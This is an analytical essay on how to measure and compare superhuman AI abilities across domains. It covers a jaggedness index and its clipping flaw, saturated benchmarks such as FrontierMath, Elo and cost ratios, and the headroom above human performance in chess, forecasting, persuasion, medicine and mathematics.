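The laboratory could measure ability at both proofs and reviews in pieces of work per day. Most abilities have no such unit, so comparing a superhuman AI's abilities requires another scale. The usual choice is the variation among people, which works well near human level but badly far above it.

### The jaggedness index

Morris and colleagues calculate their index in three steps. They start by scoring the AI on each task in human standard deviations. The standard deviation is a measure of how widely people's results spread around the average, so a score of 2 means that the AI is two such spreads above the average person. For task *i*,

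*z*ᵢ = (*x*ᵢ − *μ*ᵢ) / *σ*ᵢ

where *x* is the AI's result, *μ* is the human average and *σ* is the human standard deviation. They then clip the scores at a limit *C*, such as 3. Any score above 3 becomes 3, and any score below −3 becomes −3. The index *J* is the standard deviation of the clipped scores *z*′ across all *N* tasks:

*J* = √( (1/*N*) Σ (*z*′ᵢ − mean of *z*′)² )

Their worked example uses two Google models and two tests, a 15-question mathematics competition called AIME and the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI-1.

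| Model | Test | Human average | Human standard deviation | Model's result | Score (*z*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | AIME 2025 | 6.24 | 3.5 | 13.20 | 1.99 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | ARC-AGI-1 | 64.2% | 22.8% | 41% | −1.02 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | AIME 2025 | 6.24 | 3.5 | 14.25 | 2.29 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | ARC-AGI-1 | 64.2% | 22.8% | 75% | 0.47 |

With only two tasks, the index is half the gap between the scores. It is 1.50 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.91 for Gemini 3 Pro, so the newer model is smoother. This example only illustrates the method, because two tasks are too few to describe a model and both models are now old.

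Measured unevenness also depends on which people the model is compared with. Morris and colleagues treat the AIME baseline as a group of experts, while the puzzle baseline is closer to the general public. Against these baselines, a model equally far above the general public at mathematics and puzzles would look weaker at mathematics.

The tests also have ceilings. Full marks would give a score of 2.50 on AIME and 1.57 on ARC-AGI-1, so a model that made no mistakes on either would have an index of about 0.47. That figure would reflect how hard people find the two tests and would not show which of the model's abilities was stronger.

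### What clipping does above human level

Suppose an AI scores 4, 6 and 30 standard deviations above the human average on three tasks. The standard deviation of those scores is about 11.8. If scores are capped at 3, all three become 3 and the index is 0, so the AI counts as perfectly smooth, just like one that scored 4 on every task.

Clipping can even make growing unevenness look like shrinking unevenness. If the AI's predecessor scored 2, 2.5 and 3, its index was about 0.41. The new model is far more uneven by the unclipped measure, but its index is zero, so a developer tracking the index would conclude that the abilities were evening out.

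Morris and colleagues have good reason to clip scores, because one enormous score would otherwise dominate the profile, and a task that no human can do may have a human standard deviation of zero, which makes the score infinite. They call the limit "somewhat arbitrary" and suggest tying it to a point on the human scale, such as the 99.9th percentile, which is about 3.1 standard deviations above the average. That makes the limit easier to interpret, but the index cannot measure differences among abilities that are all above it.

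Another method uses the median absolute deviation, which is the typical distance from the middle score. For 4, 6 and 30, the middle score is 6, the distances from it are 2, 0 and 24, and the median distance is 2. This registers some unevenness above human level. But the result would still be 2 if the highest score were 300, because the method ignores outliers by design, and here we want to measure the outlier.

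Removing the limit would not be enough, because the human standard deviation is a poor unit this far above the human average. If an ability follows a bell curve, about eight people alive today are 6 standard deviations above the average, and probably nobody is at 7. A score of 30 standard deviations is therefore far beyond any person who could be used to check the scale. The unit also depends on how much people differ. Suppose the human average is 100 in two domains, with a standard deviation of 5 in one and 25 in the other. An AI that scores 200 in both is 20 standard deviations above the average in the first and 4 in the second, only because people differ less in the first.

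### Other scales that end at the best human

Several other measures reach their maximum score at or below the level of the best human. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) divides intelligence into ten abilities worth up to 10% each and gives full marks for matching a well-educated adult. GPT-5 scored 57% overall but already had the full 10% for mathematics. Later advances in mathematics therefore can't raise the score, including the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that an Anthropic employee found with internal Claude models in November 2026. Systems B and C, from the report's first table, would also earn full marks in mathematics.

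*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) places a system on each of ten faculties by the percentage of people it outperforms. That can't exceed 100%.

A more ambitious proposal gives different abilities a common unit, which is how rare success is among people. Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, set the difficulty of a test question at

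*L* = −log_B(*p*)

where *p* is the share of the world's population that would answer it correctly. If the base *B* is 10, one person in ten can answer a question at level 1, and one in a thousand can answer a question at level 3. Few tests have a sample of the whole world, so they ask a language model to extrapolate from the people who took the test. They apply the method to 18 kinds of ability and knowledge, and find that current AI stands higher on knowledge than on the other dimensions. Rarity means the same thing for memory as for reasoning, so this is a real common scale. But with about eight billion people, it runs out just below level 10, where only one person succeeds. If nobody succeeds, *p* is zero and the formula has no value.

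A scale can also have no upper limit and still not measure the size of a lead. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) compares an AI with teams of experts and defines a "standardized margin" for each family of tasks:

*m* = average lead / (standard deviation of the lead / √*n*)

where *n* is the number of tasks. An AI passes in a family if *m* is at least 2 or so, which means that its lead is unlikely to be luck. But *m* grows with the number of tasks. Suppose the AI leads by 5 points on average, with a standard deviation of 20. Its margin is 2.5 on 100 tasks and 5 on 400. Testers who used *m* to draw a profile would find the AI strongest wherever they had written the most questions.

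### When a test runs out

All these scales need tests, and a test can't be used to rank systems once they can answer nearly all of it. This happened to Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems run by the research group Epoch AI. The best score was about 5% when the tier appeared in July 2025, according to the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI (量子位's *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026)), and Epoch had warned that some of the problems might stay unsolved for decades. In September 2026, Epoch declared the tier saturated after OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% and solved the last problem that no AI had solved.

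Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) explains that the tier has 43 problems, two of which are public. Scores are based on the other 41, and Astra solved 40 of them, or 97.6%. A system much better at mathematics could gain only one more problem. Until June 2026 the test also had a lower, hidden ceiling, because a flawless system could have lost marks on any problem whose official answer was wrong. Epoch then corrected 12 of the original 50 problems and removed 7.

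A harder test can separate models that score near the maximum on an easier one, but it no longer separates weaker models, which all score near zero. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduces 68 problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, all unsolved when Epoch chose them. Three models have scores on both tests.

| Model | Tier 4 | FrontierMath Erdős |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.0% | 0% |
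| Claude Fable 5 | 90.2% | 0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 97.6% | 3% |

Tier 4 separates Sol from Fable 5 but can hardly show how far ahead Astra is. The Erdős problems are hard enough to measure systems much stronger than Astra, though they don't separate the two weaker models. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) records that AI systems or people had already solved 17 of the new test's 68 problems by 29 October. If a solution enters a later model's training data, that problem becomes useless for testing the model.

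Saturated tests, on which a model scores at or near the maximum, can make uneven abilities look even. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 98% on Tier 4, 99.9% on the puzzle test ARC-AGI-3 and 100% on ExploitBench, a test of hacking. These scores are almost equal, but Astra's hacking ability might be just above the level needed for the hardest questions and its puzzle-solving far above it, or the reverse.

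Open problems can test superhuman mathematics because a computer can check the proofs, but few other domains have such a check. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) proposes a partial substitute, in which people judge specific, falsifiable claims about an answer when they can't verify the whole of it. For example, someone who can't follow a long proof might still confirm that one step divides by zero. The paper warns against using the method in domains where a small, checkable piece of evidence can't expose a wrong answer, which may be true of a ten-year plan. An AI might therefore appear strongest in mathematics partly because people can measure superhuman ability more easily there.

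### Scales that reach further

Four kinds of scale can measure ability above the level of the best individual human. Which of an AI's abilities comes out stronger can depend on the scale used, as these invented figures for one AI show.

| Scale | Translation | Chip design |
|---|---|---|
| Elo lead over the best human | 400 points | 400 points |
| Speed, compared with the best human | 1,000 times | 10 times |
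| Experts needed to match it | 5 | 5,000 |
| Share of the distance from the best human to perfection | 90% | 10% |

The AI is equally strong at translation and chip design when measured by Elo rating. It is stronger at translation when measured by speed or closeness to perfection, and stronger at chip design when measured by the number of experts needed to match it. All four measurements could be true of the same system. Five careful translators who corrected each other's work might come close to a perfect translation, though slowly, while chip design has so much room for improvement that thousands of engineers could contribute.

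**Elo ratings** turn the results of contests into points. A player who leads by *D* points should score, on average,

1 / (1 + 10^(−*D*/400))

of the available points per game, so a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. The method needs contests that each side sometimes wins. If an AI beats the best human in every game, the results show only that its lead is large, and measuring it takes a chain of opponents of intermediate strength, most of which would have to be other AIs. Outside games, judges can compare two essays or two designs, provided they can tell which is better.

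Equal Elo leads needn't reflect equal differences in skill. Luck lets weak players win some games of backgammon, so winning ten times as often as an opponent may take a much larger advantage in skill there than in chess. When chess programs are close to perfect play, most games between them end in draws, so a better program gains few Elo points.

**Speed and cost ratios** require a task that humans and the AI can both do to the same standard. Binder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, applies them to open problems in mathematics, which he ranks by how often the titles and abstracts of papers mention them. From 1975 to 2025, mathematicians solved about 1% of the top 300 each year. In the six months from May 2026, AI systems, sometimes with people's help, solved them between 39 and 96 times as fast, depending on the rank. The highest ratio is based on only five solved problems in the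 top ten and the lowest on only four ranked 11 to 30, so the difference is weak evidence that AI does better on the most famous problems.

Cost ratios depend even more on what one counts. Binder estimates, with a lot of uncertainty, that the computing for a typical successful solution cost about $110. A human would have needed at least about four months, a single paper's worth of work. If a mathematician costs $100,000 a year, the AI was over 300 times cheaper. But Epoch also made extra attempts on the Erdős problems with Astra, at larger budgets. These attempts cost more than $220,000 in total and solved five problems. The successful ones cost between $47 and $1,384 each, but with the failures included, each solved problem cost about $44,000. A fair comparison would also include human failures, but nobody has a record of those.

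The ratio can't be calculated for tasks that people have failed to do. Binder puts the cost of solving the Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations of fluid flow, at $2.7 million. That would pay for 27 years of a mathematician's time, but mathematicians had already spent far more time than that without solving it, so the human cost is unknown. Time horizons have the same limitation because they measure tasks by how long skilled people take to complete them.

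**The number of experts needed** to match an AI can be compared across domains. Genewein and colleagues use tens of thousands of experts working on one problem for ten years as a threshold, but varying the size of the group turns it into a scale. Unlike a percentile, this scale continues well beyond the level of the best person.

Nobody can run such a trial, so what a huge group would achieve has to be estimated, and the history of a field offers a rough way to do it. By Binder's count, AI made more than 25 years of normal progress on the top 300 math problems in half a year, about 50 times the historical rate. Those 25 years exceed the ten in DeepMind's yardstick, but mathematicians had spread their effort over many problems, whereas the yardstick assumes that everyone works on one.

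The scale fails for tasks where extra people don't help. Genewein and colleagues define a group's performance as the best it could achieve, whether through its best member or through a team of the ideal size. Suppose only one person can do the persuading in a face-to-face conversation, and advisers don't help. System C is only 5 points better than the best human persuader, but no number of persuaders could match it. By contrast, 5,000 mathematicians might match its 170-point lead at proof-writing. The scale would therefore rank persuasion as C's largest lead, even though it is the smallest in points.

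Anyone using this scale must also decide how many copies of the AI to compare with the group. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026), which models firms that can employ humans and AIs, distinguishes competence from coordination. An AI is "supercompetent" if it is more competent than every human in every productive domain. It is "supercooperative" if the output per worker of a firm staffed only by such AIs grows without limit as the firm grows. One copy of an AI might match ten experts in biology and ten in law. If biological work were easier to divide than legal work, a million copies might match the whole profession in biology but only a few hundred lawyers.

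**Distance from optimal play** can be measured without reference to humans, but only where the optimum is known, as it is for checkers and Connect Four. Nobody knows what perfect persuasion would look like. An AI could halve the distance between the best human and perfection in every domain where the optimum is known, and so be perfectly even on this scale. Its lead over people would still be small in domains where they are nearly perfect and large in domains where they are far from it.

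### Comparisons that need no common scale

A sceptic might conclude from this disagreement among scales that there is no fact of the matter about whether C is more uneven than B. In support, the sceptic could cite Lewis (2026), who argues in *General capability* that there is no good scale even for AI capability as a whole. A good scale would have equal steps, as degrees Celsius do, but a small rise in a test score may reflect a large gain in ability or hardly any.

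The sceptic is right that, without a common scale, nobody can compare the sizes of C's leads in different domains. But we can tell which of two systems is better at a task without knowing by how much, and that is enough to prove some unevenness exists.

If two AI systems each beat the other in some domain, at least one of them is uneven on every scale that preserves which system is better in each domain. Suppose system B is better than system C at persuasion, and C is better than B at proof-writing. If both were even on such a scale, each would have the same level in every domain. B's level would then have to be higher than C's because of persuasion and lower because of proof-writing, which is impossible. We can't tell from this which of the two is uneven.

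Testers could also compare some abilities by pitting them against each other. To compare an AI's skill at breaking into computers with its skill at securing them, they could have one copy attack systems that another copy had secured. If the attacker got in 70 times out of 100, attack would be the stronger skill under those conditions. If a new version of the AI, playing both sides, got in 40 times out of 100, the balance would have shifted towards defence, regardless of how either skill had changed on other scales. Testers could do the same with lying and detecting lies, or with forging documents and spotting forgeries.

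The result would be objective, but it would depend on the rules, such as how much time each side has and how many flaws the software starts with. That is a reason to copy the conditions people face, since a hospital cares whether attackers can get into its own machines.

Comparative advantage is another way to compare abilities, because the units cancel. In the laboratory, the AI's lead over a person was 20 times larger for proofs than for reviews. If the AI's proofs and the person's were equally long, counting pages instead of proofs would multiply both figures by the same number and leave the 20 unchanged. The calculation only works for tasks a person can do, which excludes proofs that no human could write. Where an AI is that far ahead, and its abilities are never tested against each other, the sceptic may be right that nothing settles which ability is stronger.

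## How much room there is above human performance

An AI's lead over people in a domain can't exceed the room above human performance, which varies enormously between domains. Tic-tac-toe has no room against a competent opponent, because people already play it perfectly. Chess has some, since programs beat every human, but perfect play sets a limit. Arithmetic speed has far more, since most people need minutes to multiply two six-digit numbers on paper, while a laptop can do billions of such multiplications in a second.

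An AI that performed as well as possible at all three tasks would draw with us at tic-tac-toe, win nearly every game of chess and calculate many billions of times faster than we do. Its leads would be extremely uneven even though it had no weakness left to fix. So if an AI kept improving itself, its lead over people in each task would approach the headroom in that task, which differs widely between tasks.

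Researchers disagree most about domains that give one party power over another, such as strategy, forecasting and persuasion.

### What sets the limits

Genewein and colleagues list six kinds of limit that would constrain even a superintelligence: physics, the pace of real time, the difficulty of manipulating matter, ignorance, computational complexity and logic. Some of these limits are far above human performance, and others are close to it.

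Arithmetic has the most room above human performance before it reaches physical limits. By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit at room temperature takes at least about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. One joule, roughly the energy needed to lift an apple a metre, could therefore erase more than 10²⁰ bits.

In a game like chess, the limit is perfect play. Every position is a win, a draw or a loss if both sides play perfectly, and a perfect player never makes a move that worsens that result. But against an opponent who makes mistakes, some perfect moves are better than others. If you open tic-tac-toe in a corner, every reply except the centre loses, whereas if you open in the centre, only four of the eight replies lose. Both openings are perfect, but the corner wins more often against a small child, so the room above human performance depends partly on the opponent.

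Chance limits forecasting. A common measure of a forecast is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability a forecaster gives and what happens, where 1 means the event occurred and 0 means it didn't. Lower is better. If the true probability is *p* and the forecaster says *q*, the expected score is

*p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)²

The first term is unavoidable error. For an event with a 70% chance, it is 0.21. A forecaster who says 60% can expect a score of 0.22, so a perfect forecaster would do only 0.01 better.

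But some of what looks like chance is missing information. Suppose the 70% is an average over two equally common kinds of case, one with a 95% chance and the other with 45%. A forecaster who can tell them apart can expect a score of about 0.15, well below the supposed minimum of 0.21. Whether an AI could tell them apart depends on where the information is. The information might be in public records too long for anyone to read, or it might depend on a decision a president hasn't made yet.

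In chaotic systems, small errors grow until the forecast is useless. Lawfare's *Myth of the AI Oracle* cites Edward Lorenz, known for the "butterfly effect", who concluded that precise forecasts of the very distant future seem to be impossible. If errors in a weather forecast double every two days, measuring today's weather 1,000 times more precisely adds about 20 days of useful forecasts, because the errors can double about ten more times before they become too large. Another 20 days would require measurements a million times as precise as the original ones.

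Computational complexity can have a similar effect. If a task requires checking every combination of *n* switches, there are 2ⁿ cases, and a computer 1,000 times faster can handle only about ten more switches. But Genewein and colleagues point out that such limits often apply only to the worst cases, and that approximate solutions often do well in practice. Finding the shortest route through a set of points is hard in general, yet in 2006 researchers found the shortest route through a particular set of 85,900 points.

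Physical experiments take time however fast the experimenter thinks. Suppose people need two years to design a drug and five years to test it. An AI that designs it in an afternoon cuts the total from seven years to about five, so it is 1.4 times as fast. But if people usually fail three times before they succeed, they need 28 years. An AI that chose the right drug first would still need five years to test it, but it would be 5.6 times as fast overall.

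Some tasks are logically impossible, such as writing a program that can tell whether any given program will ever stop. Genewein and colleagues add that it is hard to tell from the general limits whether a superintelligence could do a particular thing, such as cure ageing.

### The case for little headroom in strategy, forecasting and persuasion

The computer scientists Barak and Edelman, in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022), accept for the sake of argument that an AI could far surpass all humans in many fields, but they doubt that long-term strategy would be one of them. As a plan extends further ahead, chaos makes its results harder to predict, until a sophisticated model does no better than a rule of thumb. They imagine a firm with a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers competing against a firm made up entirely of AIs. The second firm's only advantage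 is its AI chief executive, which they expect to be worth much less than an AI engineer.

Barak and Edelman's evidence comes partly from tests the Swedish army gave to young men. Men who later ran companies with at least 250 employees had scored about 0.85 standard deviations above average, and doctors about 1.2. The executives earned about three times as much as the doctors. Barak and Edelman argue that if information processing were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1%, about 3 standard deviations above average.

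This is weak evidence about AI. All the scores lie within the human range, and boards also choose executives for qualities the test doesn't measure, such as their contacts. The figures are little help in estimating the value of an executive who could read every document in the company overnight.

Long-term plans also don't always run into chaos. A reader of the essay pointed out that the mathematician Richard Hamilton outlined a way to prove the Poincaré conjecture long before Grigori Perelman completed the proof. Success doesn't always require a long forecast either. A sailor can't predict the waves two weeks ahead, but can still cross an ocean by correcting course every hour. Small advantages add up over many decisions. A firm that makes the better choice 52% of the time has about a 90% chance of winning the majority of 1,001 independent choices, and is almost certain to win the majority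 of 10,001.

Barak and Edelman have an answer to this last point. The human executive in their example also has AI advisers, and so would share most of those small advantages. The AI executive's remaining lead then depends on how much a human slows decisions down or makes them worse by overruling good advice.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor say they think there are few real-world mental tasks at which AI can far surpass people, as it has in chess, where they say the main human limitation is speed. At other tasks, they argue, much of the error is "irreducible", meaning that it comes from randomness in the world, and people are already close to the limit. They predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interests or at forecasting geopolitical events such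 as elections, particularly if the forecasters work in teams with simple automated tools.

Barak and Edelman are also sceptical that a large advantage in intelligence makes persuasion much easier. They suggest that anyone who has tried to talk a dog out of a bone, or a child out of a toy, knows how little it can help.

### Replies about where the limit lies

The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) accepts that some error is irreducible but finds no reason to place the limit at human level. There is no single human level, since the best person in a village of 100 is usually worse than the best in a city of a million. The paper, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, compares their view to learning that the fastest human runs at 25 miles an hour and concluding that this is the speed of light.

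Forecasting has already passed several apparent limits. In 1980, an observer might have thought professional pundits were the best possible forecasters. The psychologist Philip Tetlock then identified "superforecasters", a small group with much better records, and later researchers found ways to combine many people's forecasts. Evolution also did not particularly select humans for the best possible Brier score, a measure of the accuracy of probability forecasts.

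These points make it unlikely that the limit is exactly at human level, but they don't show that the limit is far above that level. Sprinters also keep breaking records, but only by hundredths of a second. The AI Futures Project concedes that there may not be much room left for improvement in forecasting, and that Narayanan and Kapoor chose a good example.

Arbital's article on superintelligence argues more broadly that a limit can exist and still be very high. A supernova's heat is finite, but a flame-retardant suit wouldn't protect anyone from it. In another Arbital article, Yudkowsky claims that almost all real-world domains are "rich", meaning that they offer a great many ways to achieve most things. If so, having little room to improve at one method may not limit the result. An AI might be no better than a good pollster at forecasting an election and still be much better at winning one,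 because it could write better policies, find more volunteers or raise more money. But richness also gives rivals more options, including ways to stop a strategy that is working.

*AI Is Not Normal Technology* (2026) disputes that AI's advantage comes from speed. In protein structure prediction, accuracy had levelled off at about 40% before AlphaFold reached about 90%, and thinking faster would not have closed that gap. The essay also argues that we can't judge how random the world is from what we currently understand. This is correct, since the two kinds of case in the forecasting example would look like pure chance to anyone who couldn't distinguish them. But for the same reason, we can't assume that there are hidden patterns to find.

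In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), written with Rishi Bommasani, Kapoor and Narayanan call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. But they now put more weight on a different limit, arguing that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on capability. They also describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with verifiable answers and on open-ended ones. Such a gap might come from how AI systems learn, in which case open-ended tasks could have as much room above human performance as any others.

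### Chess, where some of the limits are known

Stafford's *Superhuman intelligence already exists* gives the highest human Elo rating on record as Magnus Carlsen's 2882 and rates the best chess engines above 3600. With a lead of 718 rating points, an engine should score about 98% of the available points in a match. This estimate is rough because engines earn their ratings mostly against other engines.

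The room above the engines is harder to measure, because nobody knows what rating a perfect player would have. If perfect play leads to a draw, as most experts believe, an engine can be far from perfect on many moves and still rarely lose. If an engine drew 90% of its games against a perfect player and lost the rest, the perfect player would score 55%, a lead of about 35 rating points. If the engine drew 99%, the perfect player would score only 50.5%.

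The room above human performance varies even within chess. Databases called tablebases record the result of perfect play from every chess position with seven or fewer pieces. With a king and queen against a king, a club player wins every time, so no program can get a better result. Experts believed for over a century that a king and knight could draw against a king and two bishops with careful defence. In the 1980s, a database by the programmer Ken Thompson showed that the bishops usually win, in up to 66 moves. Some seven-piece wins take more than 500 moves, and an engine without the database can miss them, so engines also have room to improve in some endgames.

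### Forecasting

Forecasting is a good test of Narayanan and Kapoor's view because they made a definite prediction about it. AI has improved quickly at forecasting. In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported a Brier score of 0.101 for the best model and 0.081 for superforecasters (lower is better).

Those scores come from ForecastBench, a continuing test that draws half its questions from data series such as share prices and half from prediction markets and forecasting platforms. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that, by July 2026, several AI systems were no longer statistically distinguishable from superforecasters. The top system, from the company Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions.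 The institute said its results were more consistent with parity than with an AI lead.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human forecasts all date from 2024, while the AI systems keep improving. Good Judgment has a commercial interest here because it sells superforecasters' services, but the institute acknowledges the same problem and planned a new round of human forecasts for autumn 2026.

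A more basic problem is that ForecastBench shows forecasters a recent market price for each market question. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis, compared 527 entries with the market price and found that 442 did significantly worse and none clearly beat it after a correction for the number of tests. The benchmark's own baseline models scored 51.5 on its index without the price and 68.1 with it. Always answering 50% would have scored 50, and copying the price would have scored about 70.9. The superforecasters scored 75.6 and Cassi scored 76.6.

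Systems that start from a price set largely by people may end up near human level whether or not better forecasting is possible. The questions also make it hard for a better forecaster to stand out, because about half had prices within five percentage points of 0% or 100%. If a price of 3% is correct, copying it gives an expected Brier score of 0.029. Even a forecaster who knew the outcome could improve on that by only 0.029 on average, compared with 0.25 if the correct price were 50%.

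Live tournaments avoid the problem of old human forecasts. They also avoid a weakness of tests on past events, where, as *AI Forecasting in 2026* explains, information about the outcome can leak into the AI's research. The forecasting platform Metaculus compares a team of its best human forecasters with a team of the best AI "bots". Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the bots' average score per question relative to the humans:

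| Season | Bots' score relative to the human team |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The summer gap was far from statistically significant (*p* = 0.935). Four individual humans still beat every individual bot. In a separate contest, the Metaculus Cup, humans took the top two places in spring 2026 and an AI came third. De Neufville (2026), who works with one of the competing AI companies, reports in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that a bot led the summer Cup on 20 August and that AIs held five of the top ten places.

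Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction has held up so far. AI has caught up with the best human forecasters but hasn't clearly passed them. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026) treats the next two years as the decisive test. If AI forecasting levels off near the best humans while other abilities keep improving, that will suggest a limit close to human level, whereas continued improvement will show that the limit is higher. Jutarnji list's *Stižu superprognostičari* (2026), a reprint from The Economist, also says the key question is whether prediction has limits that neither humans nor AI can pass.

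Even if there is little room to improve on human accuracy, there is a lot of room to improve on human speed and cost. Astral Codex Ten describes an AI forecast that took five minutes and cost $8, where a team of human superforecasters might take weeks and charge tens of thousands of dollars. One founder said that an AI had turned $35 into $2 million on a prediction market in seven months, using a method that depends on finding many small errors quickly. The founder didn't expect to repeat this, because the AI had used up most of the easy opportunities and rivals had begun to compete for the rest.

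### Persuasion

The evidence on persuasion is thinner. *AI Is Not Normal Technology* cites a 2025 experiment by Salvi and colleagues in which 900 participants debated either another person or GPT-4. When GPT-4 had some personal information about its opponent, it was more persuasive than a human debater in about 64% of the cases where the two differed in persuasiveness. Without that information, it had no clear advantage.

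*The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) tested 19 models on 707 political issues with nearly 77,000 participants. Training models to persuade made them up to 51% more persuasive, and changing their instructions made them up to 27% more persuasive. An experiment with an ordinary chatbot may therefore underestimate how persuasive the same technology can be. The methods that increased persuasion also tended to make the models' claims less accurate, so there may be less room above human performance for honest persuasion than for persuasion of any kind.

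Neither experiment tests Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about persuading people to act against their own interests. Narayanan and Kapoor criticise an earlier set of tests for the same reason. Some of those tests only asked people whether they believed a claim, and others asked them to give a £20 bonus to charity, which people often do willingly. A stricter test would require persuading people to do themselves real harm, which no ethical researcher would attempt. Researchers may therefore be unable to measure how far AI could exceed humans at this kind of persuasion.

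GPT-4 debated ordinary participants, so the experiment doesn't show whether it could out-argue a leading barrister. The model is also several generations old.

### Medicine and mathematics

In medicine, AI's measured lead over physicians depends on the type of case. *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, October 2026) compared the company's MAI-DxO system with generalist physicians on simulated cases in which both had to ask questions and order tests before making a diagnosis. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the AI was right 83% of the time and the physicians 36%. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%.

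The AI's odds of a right answer, meaning the number of right answers for each wrong one, were about 8.7 times the physicians' on the very hard cases and about 4.5 times on the typical ones. The lead was larger on the hard cases partly because the journal publishes cases that doctors find difficult. The physicians were also generalists, and specialists might have done better in their own fields. On the typical cases, nobody could have beaten the physicians by more than 53 percentage points, and the limit may be lower if some cases contained too little information to diagnose with certainty.

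Mathematics has few of the limits that affect forecasting or medicine. A proof involves no chance, no waiting for patients and no opponent. In November 2026, a mathematician at Anthropic announced a proof, found with Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) notes that the proof extends to a more general version of the hypothesis, and that people working without AI announced a separate proof of the general version on the same day.

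If AI helped settle a question that people had failed to answer for 167 years, mathematics had room above what people had achieved. But if people can also prove the general version without AI, AI's advantage in this case may be more speed than an ability to find what humans never could.

### Comparing the leads

Odds allow a rough comparison between these fields.

| Task | Human opponents | Odds in the AI's favour |
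|---|---|---|
| Chess | The highest-rated player ever | About 62 to 1 |
| Very hard diagnoses | Generalist physicians | 8.7 to 1 |
| More typical diagnoses | Generalist physicians | 4.5 to 1 |
| Debate | Ordinary participants | About 1.8 to 1 |
| Forecasting | A team of ten top forecasters | About even |

The measured leads in the table differ greatly between fields and within medicine, but they can't be used to rank the fields by headroom because the comparisons were made in different ways. The chess and debate figures come from contests, while the medical ones compare success rates. The humans compared range from ordinary people to the best in history, and the AI systems range from GPT-4 to the latest models.

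An AI's small lead over humans could mean that the domain has little headroom, but it could also mean that the AI was old, that the human opponents were unusually good, or that most of the questions were nearly settled. One clear result above a supposed limit refutes it, while many failures to exceed it are much weaker evidence that the limit is real. For more than a century, nobody found a way to win the chess endgame of two bishops against a knight, even though a win was possible.

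## Whether abilities rise together, and what that means for forecasts

Headroom limits how far an ability can go, but it doesn't determine how fast the ability gets there or which abilities pass human level first. If an AI's abilities rose in step, the last would pass the best humans soon after the first, and forecasters could give one date for the whole change. Scores on AI tests tend to rise together, but the gaps between abilities can still grow.

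### A single factor behind many tests

In 1904, the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. He proposed a general factor, a single statistical quantity that accounts for much of the variation in scores across many tests.

AI models show the same pattern. Epoch AI calculated how similarly pairs of benchmarks (standard tests) rank AI models, on a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as two math tests, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories.

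Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, a 2025 analysis, starts from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines 39 benchmarks into one score for each model. It then applies principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of test scores that captures as much of the variation between models as possible. The largest component captured about half the variation and gave every benchmark a positive weight. A second component was much smaller and only borderline significant. Models scored high on it if they were good at carrying out tasks on a computer but poor at vision and advanced mathematics. It was named "Claudiness" because the top five models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude. Epoch filled in many missing scores using similar models, which may have made the models look more alike than they are.

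*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) collected scores for 39 models on 14 benchmarks, though more than half of the possible scores were missing. Nineteen models had scores on all five core tests, which cover general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, programming and advanced science. Among those models, one component accounted for 90% of the variation in scores.

Part of that figure comes from models improving over time. Later models are better than early ones at nearly everything, so almost any two tests will correlate across several years of releases. After Krakauer removed the trend over time, the share fell to 77%, which is closer to what Ilić and Gignac found in an earlier analysis of far more models.

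| Analysis | Models | Tests | Share of variation captured by the largest factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Those with at least 8 scores | Benchmarks from 2023 onwards | About 50% |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | About 66% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |
| Krakauer, with the time trend removed | 19 | 5 | 77% |
| Typical studies of people | None | Sets of mental tests | 40–60% |

Krakauer argues that the factor is weakening. On four of the tests, its share was 92% for models from March 2023 to March 2024, 80% for the next six months and 64% after that, when models trained to reason at length appeared. But the last figure comes from only four models, which Krakauer accepts is too few to confirm a change. Models released close together also differ less in overall ability, which can lower the factor's share even if nothing else has changed.

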